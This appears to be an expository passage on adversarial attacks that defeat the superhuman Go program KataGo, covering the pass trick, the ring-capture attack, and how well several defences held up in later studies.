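Go provides the clearest evidence that a program can become extremely strong through self-play and still be easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues trained attackers that beat the superhuman program KataGo but lose to amateurs, and found two weaknesses in KataGo. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

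The researchers then blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker that got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

People can use the second attack without a computer's help. An expert player on the research team learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

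In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that examined enough positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a defended version that examined 4,096 positions per move, well above the number needed for superhuman play.

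Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | New attacker's results |
|---|---|
| More training from positions where the attack is under way | Won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | Won 81% at 512 positions per move |
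| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | Also won with ring attacks |

The third result makes it unlikely that KataGo's usual type of network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of choosing moves has little incentive to explore unusual positions. This differs from the problem in rock-paper-scissors. Go hides no information, so a perfect player could choose every move deterministically, and a learner need not lose one skill to gain another.

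The nine rounds of mutual training are the closest of these defences to training against an opponent pool. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and its training data included games from earlier rounds. There was no sign of cycling, and with a modest amount of search the final defender beat the attackers from all the previous rounds. Yet the new attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, needed less than 5% of the final defender's computing power to beat it, using another variation on the ring.

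The defence did make the program harder to beat, since attackers needed much more training when the final defender examined more positions per move. Wang and colleagues suggest that regularised methods such as R-NaD, or large and varied pools like AlphaStar's, might produce more robust Go programs than ordinary self-play, though the pools would need more computing power.
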